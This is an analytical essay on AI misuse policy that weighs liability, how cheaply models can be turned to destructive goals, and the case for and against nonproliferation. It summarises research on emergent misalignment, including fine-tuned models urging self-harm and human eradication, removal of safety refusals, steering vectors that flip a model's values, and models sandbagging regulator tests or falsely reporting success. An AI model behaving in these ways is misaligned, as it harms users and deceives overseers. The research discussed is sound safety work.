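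Thallam proposes that Congress require companies to report incidents. The public would then rely less on victims and journalists to discover break-ins, and the law would help close the gap in attribution that makes social media so hard to regulate. But it would depend on companies noticing what their agents had done. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 interactions to find three cases, and a less diligent company could honestly report that it knew of none.

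Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as a key way to slow the frontier and end the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. This gives policy a larger role than their original essay did. In 2025 they thought liability had important limitations, including the difficulty of proving what caused a harm and the risk of discouraging innovation.

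Liability would raise *s*, the share of the harm that a company expects to pay for, giving it a reason to buy safeguards it now does without. Liability works best for moderate harm that victims can trace, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It is much less effective against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over. To prevent one, regulators would need the power to stop a dangerous test before it does harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are not confident that governments will manage even ordinary policymaking. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they complain of "sclerosis" in the US federal government and warn that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, they may be forced into more drastic and less effective measures.

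## Estimating how cheaply AI can be aligned to destructive goals

Lost customers, lawsuits and regulators can give a company reasons to control its AI, but they do little to deter someone who wants an AI system to do harm. If alignment is easy, it may also be easy for them to align a system to destructive goals.

### The symmetry argument

The common alignment methods largely reward the answers a trainer prefers, and they work the same way whatever those preferences are. So if a hospital can use them to align a model cheaply, a poisoner with the same model and skills should be able to as well.

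Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". Their main worry is censorship and manipulation. China's internet regulator reportedly makes AI companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The techniques that make a model refuse these prompts also stop models from explaining how to make bombs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, quote the developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from written principles, admitting that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

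The Chinese example shows that the methods work for whoever controls the training. It shows less about cost, because the companies own their models and have government backing. Ball and Hackemann focus on states and large developers for a similar reason. Smaller groups that adapt someone else's model have fewer resources and reach fewer people.

### A paradox and a tradeoff

*The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) makes a stronger claim: the better developers align a model, the easier it may become for others to misalign it. Its premise is that a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad. Training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model knows. An adversary may then be able to reverse the model's values while leaving its other abilities intact.

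They illustrate this with the long list of numbers that makes up a language model's internal state. Let *v*(*x*) be the state just before the model gives a neutral answer to a question *x* about Vladimir Putin. The state before a pro-Putin answer is then roughly

*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the same for every question. Someone with access to the model's internals can add *c* and turn neutral answers into propaganda. West and Aydin think that better alignment makes *c* a more accurate measure of the difference between good and bad answers, so that adding it works more reliably. They also describe attacks that need no such access, including one in which a second model rewrites the aligned model's answers. Even perfect alignment would not prevent that attack, because the rewriting happens outside the model.

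An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the premise. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned answer to less than 1% of their multiple-choice questions. When they asked it to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose, the figure was 99%. The model could plainly identify the bad answers, but the researchers were only checking that their questions worked, and identifying bad answers on request is very different from carrying out a harmful plan.

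West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece. They do not measure whether better-aligned models are easier to turn to destructive goals, and they call for others to study the paradox systematically. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, instead attributes models' continued vulnerability to their ability to learn from a user's instructions, which is also much of what makes them useful. On his account, a model could become easier to misuse as it became more versatile, even if nobody had refined its values. Developers tend to improve versatility and alignment together, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

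Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a similar problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. A misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, while the people who command an aligned one may take power from everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.

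Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whose aims the system serves. If it served everyone whose interests count morally, there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but too poorly to carry out a dictator's long, complicated plan. And a system could share its makers' present goals without adopting their new ones if they later changed their minds, which would make it less useful to someone who wanted to redirect it.

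These replies show that alignment doesn't by definition lead to misuse, but they offer limited reassurance in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that other people can use the same alignment techniques to replace a system's original aims with their own. A sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might prevent this. But customers don't want an assistant that defies them, and many safety researchers want systems that people can correct, which would also let the wrong people change them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore favour work on robustness, which makes a system's behaviour more stable without giving anyone finer control over it. They also recommend outside controls and better governance, and they admit that their conclusions about AGI are speculative.

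The symmetry argument seems right about the methods. Its weak point is the condition that the poisoner has the same model and skills as the hospital. It also leaves out what he must do after the model follows his instructions.

### Three costs

To do harm with AI, an attacker has to obtain a capable model, get it to serve his aim and carry out the act. We can call the costs of these steps the building, alignment and execution costs. The symmetry argument is only about the alignment cost. The invented figures below show what happens if that cost falls by 99%, from $50,000 to $500.

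| Invented attacker | Building cost | Execution cost | Total before | Total after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model to help with a physical attack | $200 million | $2 million | $202.05 million | $202.0005 million | 0.02% |
| Downloads a model to help with the same attack | $0 | $2 million | $2.05 million | $2.0005 million | 2.4% |
| Downloads a model to commit online fraud | $0 | $1,000 | $51,000 | $1,500 | 97% |

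Cheaper alignment makes almost no difference to the two attackers who plan physical attacks, but it is decisive for the fraudster because he pays little for anything else. For the same reason, a policy that raised the cost of alignment would do the most to stop attackers like him.

Executing an attack can take more than money. An attacker may also need skills that take months of practice, and he may risk arrest each time he buys materials. AI may make execution easier by teaching him those skills or doing the work itself. In a cyberattack, the AI can do most of the work, so execution might cost little more than the computing time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a human operator. In a biological attack, somebody still has to work in a laboratory, at least until robots can do it.

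The resources needed to align AI to destructive goals also depend on how deep a change the attacker wants. Ball and Hackemann compare what different methods require. Filtering a model's initial training data takes a very large amount of computing power and a high level of expertise. Further training of a finished model takes moderate to high levels of both. Instructions and filters added while the model is running can require almost no resources, but their effects are superficial. An attacker who can start from a finished model avoids filtering the initial training data, which takes the most resources.

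### Emergent misalignment

There is evidence that a small amount of training can make a well-behaved model misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a comparatively small set of examples, all of them insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because the misbehaviour spreads far beyond what the training covered.

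To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and have another AI model score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish.

The results vary widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from 1,344 answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code had a much weaker effect in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), where about 2% to 5% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned models remained as coherent as before, so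 incoherence doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

Malicious examples may not be necessary. Another paper titled *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless data, including a set of scatological preferences. These rates are similar to some of those for insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues found almost no effect when they fine-tuned models on the same prompts as the harmful data, paired with good answers. Both results could be right if some odd but harmless material causes misalignment and ordinary good answers don't.

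*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two explanations that would support West and Aydin's case. One group of researchers found internal features that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and control the effect. Another found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converge on a shared representation of general misalignment. If these explanations are right, models may already contain something like the single distinction between good and bad that West and Aydin think an adversary could reverse.

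But a broadly misaligned model may be of little use to an attacker, because it doesn't reliably obey him. A model that advises its user to electrocute himself isn't doing what he wants, and someone who wants help poisoning other people can't rely on a model that sometimes gives him bad advice about his own safety or equipment. He also has little control over how the model misbehaves. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 sets of fine-tuning data on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

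Broad misbehaviour also seems less durable than the narrow behaviour that causes it. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), researchers diluted four misaligned models by blending in the effects of unrelated, harmless training. The models stopped giving misaligned answers to general questions before they stopped giving the bad advice they had been fine-tuned to give. An attacker would care more about the narrow behaviour, because he can choose it.

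Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that training can cheaply make a model behave worse, but it gives little reason to think that training can cheaply make a model pursue a particular bad goal.

### How long safeguards last

An attacker can take a model that already follows instructions and remove its trained refusals, so that it follows harmful instructions too. He may therefore not need to give the model new aims.

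Aligning AI to destructive goals seems to require few resources. Domingues and colleagues distinguish it from emergent misalignment and cite earlier research in which small amounts of further training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the tendencies that safety training instils as "a shallow behavioral gloss" that developers shouldn't trust when the stakes are high. They add that anyone with an open-weight model can reverse its safety training. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an attacker has to look for prompts that get past its refusals, and the developer can watch for such attempts.

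The symmetry argument therefore understates the problem in one respect. The developer has already paid for the expensive part of alignment, which is making the model follow instructions. The attacker has to pay only to remove the refusals, so aligning the model to a destructive goal could cost him far less than the company spent aligning it to a good one.

An attacker who removes a model's refusals also inherits its faults. If the model tends to cheat on difficult tasks and report success, as Christiano says current training encourages, it may do the same to him. At best, he gets the obedience that the developer managed to produce, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* group that developers haven't solved alignment. This matters little if he wants a convincing email, but much more if he wants an agent to work for weeks on a plan whose intermediate steps he can't check.

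### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for AI. But in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that comes close to testing this comparison between AI and the internet.

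Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The AI group therefore had no building cost and probably very little alignment cost, so the trial is a fairly direct test of whether AI reduces the execution cost.

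Access to AI did little, if anything, to help people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

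This may be partly because novices can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which makes sense if laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In an unplanned analysis, they combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. Even a doubling of the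 number of people able to make a weapon that could kill millions would be alarming.

The trial also made success easier by leaving out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and the participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. But the participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and all the models dated from August 2025 or earlier. AI has improved considerably since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for novices using mid-2025 models. It didn't test how much a 2026 model would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

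### What each kind of easy alignment gives an attacker

If alignment by default were true, an attacker could get an obedient model from ordinary training. But if ordinary training also gave models good values, which the joint statement in Asterisk includes in its broader sense of alignment, he would have to train those values away. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this might not take much training, at least with current models.

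The symmetry argument is strongest if alignment is cheap. If any developer can afford to align a model, so can a criminal group that has a capable one. The alignment cost would then protect almost nobody, and society would have to rely on the building and execution costs. For online fraud, as in the invented example, the execution cost might also be very low.

The world looks safer if only experts can align AI, because few experts want to help poisoners. Those who would help might work for hostile states or companies with bad leaders, or act under threat. But this protection lasts only as long as the experts keep their models secure and monitor how people use them. Someone who downloads or steals a well-trained model gets its ability to follow instructions, and removing its refusals takes less skill than training it did.

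Control techniques that don't align a model give an attacker no way to make it share his aims. But they also don't protect anyone from him, because he is the one who has to apply them.

### Why attackers need less control

A firm may neglect safeguards because it bears too little of the harm it causes others, whereas an attacker is trying to cause that harm. He may still want some controls, such as one that stops his agent from revealing who he is, but these protect him and not his victims.

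Someone with a destructive goal can often tolerate less reliable AI, too. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task one time in 20. No company would let it pay invoices. But a fraudster who can try it on 100 people at almost no cost has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliability to slow the adoption of AI in consequential work, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the fraudster.

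This advantage depends on attackers being able to fail without losing much time or getting caught. If each attempt takes two months in a laboratory and requires suspicious purchases, an agent that succeeds one time in 20 is nearly useless. Unreliable AI should therefore be most useful for attacks that people can repeat quickly and anonymously, such as fraud and some kinds of hacking, and least useful where one mistake can ruin months of work or lead to an arrest.

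Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this asymmetry in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they say that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. This is partly a clarification, because their original essay didn't rely on slow diffusion to prevent misuse. But it does mean that slow adoption by hospitals and banks is no reason to expect attackers to adopt AI slowly, since it may only show that defenders are slow.

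For biological attacks, the May 2026 essay's argument relies instead on how hard an attack is to carry out. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is hard to write down. The trial by Hong and colleagues mainly tested whether AI can supply the know-how, because the researchers provided the materials and equipment. If later models are much better at teaching the know-how, the need for materials and equipment would still hinder an attacker, provided that somebody controls access to them.

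Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily answer the symmetry argument by saying that AI is too hard to align to destructive goals. In 2025 they warned developers against making models useless for tasks such as finding flaws in critical software. They argued that defenders would lose a valuable tool, while "motivated adversaries can train their own AI tools". This assumes that some attackers can afford to build such tools and can get them to do what they want. States and wealthy criminal organisations plausibly can, since they could probably train a tool for one kind of attack even if they couldn't build a leading general-purpose model. Someone acting alone is much less likely to manage this, and would probably have to use a model that somebody else had built.

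## Testing the case against nonproliferation

Attackers who can't build a capable model have to get one from someone else, so governments might stop them by limiting who can obtain such models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models as nonproliferation policies. They also describe nonproliferation as a mindset that keeps as much control over AI as possible with governments and model developers rather than users. A company that makes its model "forget" dangerous knowledge, or stops customers from fine-tuning it, shares this mindset even if no law requires these measures.

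Some of the objections in "AI as Normal Technology" are about whether nonproliferation can work, and others are about the harm it would do even if it did. If aligning AI to destructive goals takes few resources, some of these objections become stronger and others weaker.

### The objections

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't keep powerful AI scarce for long. Many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods, and states and rich companies can easily afford to train a leading model. Restricting all of them would take unprecedented international coordination. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also keep lowering the cost of training for everyone else.

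As the cost of training a model falls, enforcement has to cover more developers. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today and the cost halves every year. In ten years it would be about $98,000. A government that began by inspecting a few large data centres would eventually have to inspect many small businesses. Criminals could ignore any licensing rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect effective restrictions would have to become more and more draconian.

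Two papers add to these doubts about enforcement. *Small models, big threats* (2026) discusses AI systems that are risky even though they need little computing power. Regulators could judge such systems by what they can do, but the paper warns that a developer acting in bad faith could make a system do poorly on the regulator's tests while keeping its harmful abilities. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that people can also gain capabilities without a better model, for example by combining an existing one with sensitive biological data. A regulator who controlled only the models would miss these gains.

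Narayanan and Kapoor worry that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which one leak could breach. They also worry that it would leave fewer developers, so more applications would run on the same model and a flaw in that model would expose all of them. Similarly, worms written for Microsoft Windows in the 2000s could spread widely because so many computers used it.

Restrictions would also take AI away from defenders, such as software makers looking for flaws in their own programs. And only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access to leading models that safety research requires.

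Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is about political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count forecasts of AI catastrophe among these beliefs. Nobody can estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents, or a poker player calculates the odds from the rules. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

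### If alignment to destructive goals is cheap

The table shows how well each objection to nonproliferation holds up if anyone who has a capable model can get it to serve a destructive aim with almost no effort.

| Objection | Effect of cheap alignment to destructive goals |
|---|---|
| Knowledge is widespread and costs are falling | Unchanged, because it concerns the cost of building a model |
| Enforcement grows draconian | Stronger: anyone with a capable model could turn it to harm |
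| A single barrier is brittle | Stronger: more people can do harm with a leaked model |
| Concentration is dangerous | Unchanged for shared technical flaws; stronger for abuse of power |
| Defenders lose access | Weaker: wide access also arms attackers who couldn't build a model |
| Researchers lose access | Unchanged |
| Restrictions on liberty need public justification | Weaker, if there is good evidence of the danger |

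Easy alignment of this kind makes the safeguards inside a model count for less, so on the AI side the main thing left to restrict is who can get the capability at all. It also makes each failure of that restriction more damaging. Suppose 1,000 people who want to do harm obtain a leaked model. If only one in 100 has the skill to make it obey, the leak arms ten attackers. If alignment takes almost no skill or effort, it arms all 1,000. Both the harm from the leak and the benefit of preventing it would then be 100 times as large.

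This strengthens the objection about brittleness, but the objection is awkward for anyone who favours open releases. A leak is dangerous because it lets people use a model without the developer's permission or supervision, and an open-weight release does the same on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an open release also gives defenders the model, while a thief may not share a stolen one. That difference helps only if defenders can act on what they learn before attackers do. The brittleness objection shows only that a society shouldn't rely on nonproliferation alone.

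The objection about concentration also has two parts. The first is that shared flaws are dangerous, which is true whether or not attackers can easily align their own models. The second is that if a model will reliably do whatever its owner wants, the owners of the few most capable models have a great deal of power, and nonproliferation increases their power relative to everyone else. This second part is arguably the best reason for someone who takes misuse seriously to oppose nonproliferation, since governments and companies can misuse AI too.

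The argument about defenders becomes weaker. Restrictions wouldn't stop states from training their own tools for attack. But they would keep models from the attackers who gain most from easy alignment, those who can redirect a model but can't build one. Some defenders could still have access, because a developer can give selected organisations a model that it doesn't release to the public.

The objection about liberty is also somewhat weaker, because the case for restriction no longer depends on any belief about superintelligence. Someone who finds the idea of superintelligence incoherent can still accept that a few people would use an obedient, capable model to kill. A government would still have to show that a particular model makes serious harm much more likely, and the laboratory trial with novices and mid-2025 models did not show this for biological weapons. But regulators routinely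 deal with this kind of dispute over evidence about drugs and pesticides.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's principles counts against some open releases. They want policymakers to be ready to change course, and to prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if policymakers' assumptions are wrong. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The principle therefore favours delaying an open release when policymakers are unsure how dangerous the model is.

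### How the number of actors affects the risk

The value of a restriction depends partly on how many actors it excludes. If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.001, or one in 1,000. The last column of the table adds a defence that stops 99% of attacks.

| Actors with the capability | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Expected number per year | Chance if defences stop 99% of attacks |
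|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10 | 9.5% |

If each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, we would expect one catastrophe a century with ten actors and ten a year with 10,000. This is the basic argument for nonproliferation, and it doesn't require AI to be misaligned or attackers to be common.

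The calculation assumes that the actors behave independently, that they are equally able and willing to do harm, and that nobody stops them. None of these assumptions is quite right. Attackers copy one another, for example. If attacks cluster in certain years, the chance of at least one attack in an average year is lower than the formula gives, but the bad years have more attacks.

The assumption that all actors are equally able is probably the least realistic. If only 1% of the 10,000 actors could carry out an attack after getting the model, 100 actors would pose a threat, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 9.5%. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the materials, equipment and practical skill that a biological attack requires. If a model supplied the skill, a larger share of the people who have the model could carry out an attack.

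The last column shows that restriction and defence can partly substitute for each other. To bring the risk from 10,000 actors down to 1% a year, defences would have to stop 99.9% of attacks. If a restriction first cut the number of actors to 1,000, stopping 99% would be enough. A government that doubts it can do either perfectly therefore has a reason to do both.

But a restriction can also fail all at once. Suppose that ten actors have the capability and that at the start of each year there is a 5% chance of a leak that gives it to 10,000. With no defences, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is about 6%, mostly because of the possible leak. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is about 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a society would be exposed to a sudden failure. Still, a 6% chance of catastrophe in the first year is much better than the near certainty if 10,000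 actors had the capability from the beginning.

### Harm that society can recover from

The formula treats all catastrophes alike, but it matters a great deal whether society can recover from one. The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers this problem through a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make a bomb by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

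In that world, Bostrom thinks, attackers would destroy many cities. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among enough people, a few would do it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. He calls the people who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventive policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

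A technology can be this dangerous by making moderate harm very easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb with a year of work. But if the same team could make a pathogen in that year that would kill billions after a single release, somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

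Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes this from an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential for a good future. Societies routinely recover from fraud and most cyberattacks, and a society might eventually recover from devastation, though with terrible losses.

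When society can recover from attacks, their number matters, and people can learn from the early ones. When it can't, all that matters is whether the first successful attack happens. Suppose a leaky nonproliferation policy cuts the number of actors from 10,000 to 5,000, and the expected number of attacks falls from ten a year to five. That would be a great success against a recoverable harm. But the chance of at least one attack in a year would fall only from over 99.99% to 99.3%, so the policy would be almost useless against an unrecoverable harm.

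Bostrom makes a similar point about the apocalyptic residual. He estimates that halving its size might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. But when few actors have a capability, reducing their number makes more difference. For example, if ten actors together pose a yearly risk of about 1%, cutting their number to five lowers it to about 0.5%. So if a capability could cause unrecoverable harm, preventing its spread is much more useful than restricting it after thousands of people have it.

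The values of *p* and *N* in these examples are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable part of the residual. If one in a million is the yearly chance that a given person attacks, the yearly risk of at least one attack is only about 1% with 10,000 people, but about 63% with a million. A popular open-weight model could plausibly reach a million people, but few of them would have the skills and equipment to make a pathogen.

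Easy alignment alone doesn't create Bostrom's vulnerable world, because it helps attackers most with attacks such as online fraud, from which society can usually recover. Society might not recover from the worst biological attacks, but they are still hard to carry out. The case for nonproliferation would be much stronger if AI made them easy too.

Bostrom is pessimistic about partial measures against the worst technologies. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover the dangerous information, and thinks restrictions on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere. To show what reliable prevention might require, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's GDP. Few people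 would want to live like this, and the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about where strict enforcement could lead.

He does see value in buying time, though. A new technology may at first require special equipment, so for some years only a small group could misuse it, and laboratories could screen the people they hire. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone can buy a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want better screening of DNA orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. They evidently don't object to every restriction on access, but they think governments should restrict the materials for a biological attack rather than the AI model that might help someone plan it.

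### The case for restricting AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments should restrict the models too. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want countries to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Software built into a chip could also shut it down if it detected that the chip had been moved to an unauthorised country.

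They would also protect model weights from theft and forbid the release of the most dangerous ones. Their clearest proposal is an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They point out that once such a model is public, terrorists can use it indefinitely and nobody can take it back.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology people can use for good or ill should spread widely if it favours defenders. If it favours attackers, they think governments should limit its spread when the harm could become catastrophic, and they consider the matter debatable when the harm stays local. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask who gains more from a capability, so the two groups disagree mostly about the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours attackers in biology and in attacks on power grids and water systems.

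The two sides also focus on different actors. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that states can build capable AI whatever anyone does. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly agree, and think it implausible that AI companies could secure their models against the most capable states. But they want to keep AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A restriction that Russia or China could get around might still stop a terrorist group, so the objection that knowledge is widespread doesn't refute their proposal.

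Open-weight models are a more serious problem for nonproliferation. A terrorist doesn't need chips to train a model if a company in any country publishes a sufficiently capable one. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival powers would agree to a limit out of self-interest, as they did with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, for example, the United States helped secure nuclear material and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. But one country's unsecured uranium is enough for only a limited number of bombs, whereas anyone can download a model once a company has published it. An agreement on open-weight models would therefore need almost every country with a capable AI developer to comply.

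The proposal would restrict defenders less than Narayanan and Kapoor's objections suggest. A virologist who studies dangerous pathogens could prove her identity and purpose to gain access to abilities that the company withholds from anonymous customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also calls for limits on proliferation, suggests a similar approach, in which people use models over the internet and the developer watches for misuse. Wide access to a model's benefits doesn't always require wide access to its weights. But this arrangement gives the developer power over its users and a lot of information about them, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor dislike about nonproliferation.

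Both sides have doubts about licences for AI developers, one of the standard tools of nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues are doubtful because good practice changes every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would prefer to make developers presumptively liable for part of the damage if somebody uses their models to cause serious harm.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, starts from much the same facts as Narayanan and Kapoor but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they later decided they had to. Because governments may not know when they have lost that ability, he wants them to act early, with measures whose drawbacks he considers relatively small.

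If restraint gets harder every year, a government that might want it has a reason to prepare soon. But its preparations will also lose their effect because of the same trend, as Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Barnett's argument is strongest if restraint is still possible and would last long enough to be useful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how much proliferation would make an "Off Switch" for AI infeasible.

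### Thompson's objection and the reply

In the essay that praised Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson says it is normal for a technology to start a contest between attack and defence, such as the one between lockpicks and locks, that ends without destroying the world. But he suggests that the comparison with earlier technologies may fail if AI can improve itself, because cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

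In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor report the rest of Thompson's argument. He points to cyberattacks and biological risks, and thinks AI is especially abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect. He concludes that this justifies extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. He doesn't say in detail what these rules would be.

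Narayanan and Kapoor answer by naming three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people for harm they might cause but haven't yet. It places the burden on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also consider a precaution more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative would work.

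This test is useful partly because it shows that "nonproliferation" covers very different policies. An emergency order that banned all open-weight models would have all three marks. A law that banned the release of expert-level virologist models, passed after a public debate, would have only the first two. Whether that law was justified would depend partly on whether resilience was a workable alternative. That is uncertain, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

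Narayanan and Kapoor accept some restrictions. They call US export controls on chips a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. But these controls are precautionary, and they burden chip makers who haven't harmed anyone, so they have at least two of the three marks. They seem modest because they are familiar and leave most people free to do as they like. A ban on releasing a few exceptionally dangerous models might also seem modest if people got used to it.

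They also place a rumoured order on voluntary pre-release evaluations fairly low on the scale, and think these evaluations could give defenders more time to prepare. This brings them close to Thompson on the danger of unexpected abilities, because the obvious way to find those abilities is to test for them. They differ from Thompson mainly on what happens when a test finds one. If the developer can still release the model, the evaluation gives defenders a warning and some time. Thompson would apparently let the government block the release.

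Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government with the power to enforce nonproliferation would keep demanding more. They ask supporters of extraordinary intervention where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model, ban open-weight releases or restrict where AI researchers may travel. They note that the US government had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which they consider a worrying use of its power. They also point out that AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so an emergency response to it could permanently expand the state's control over what people may build and publish.

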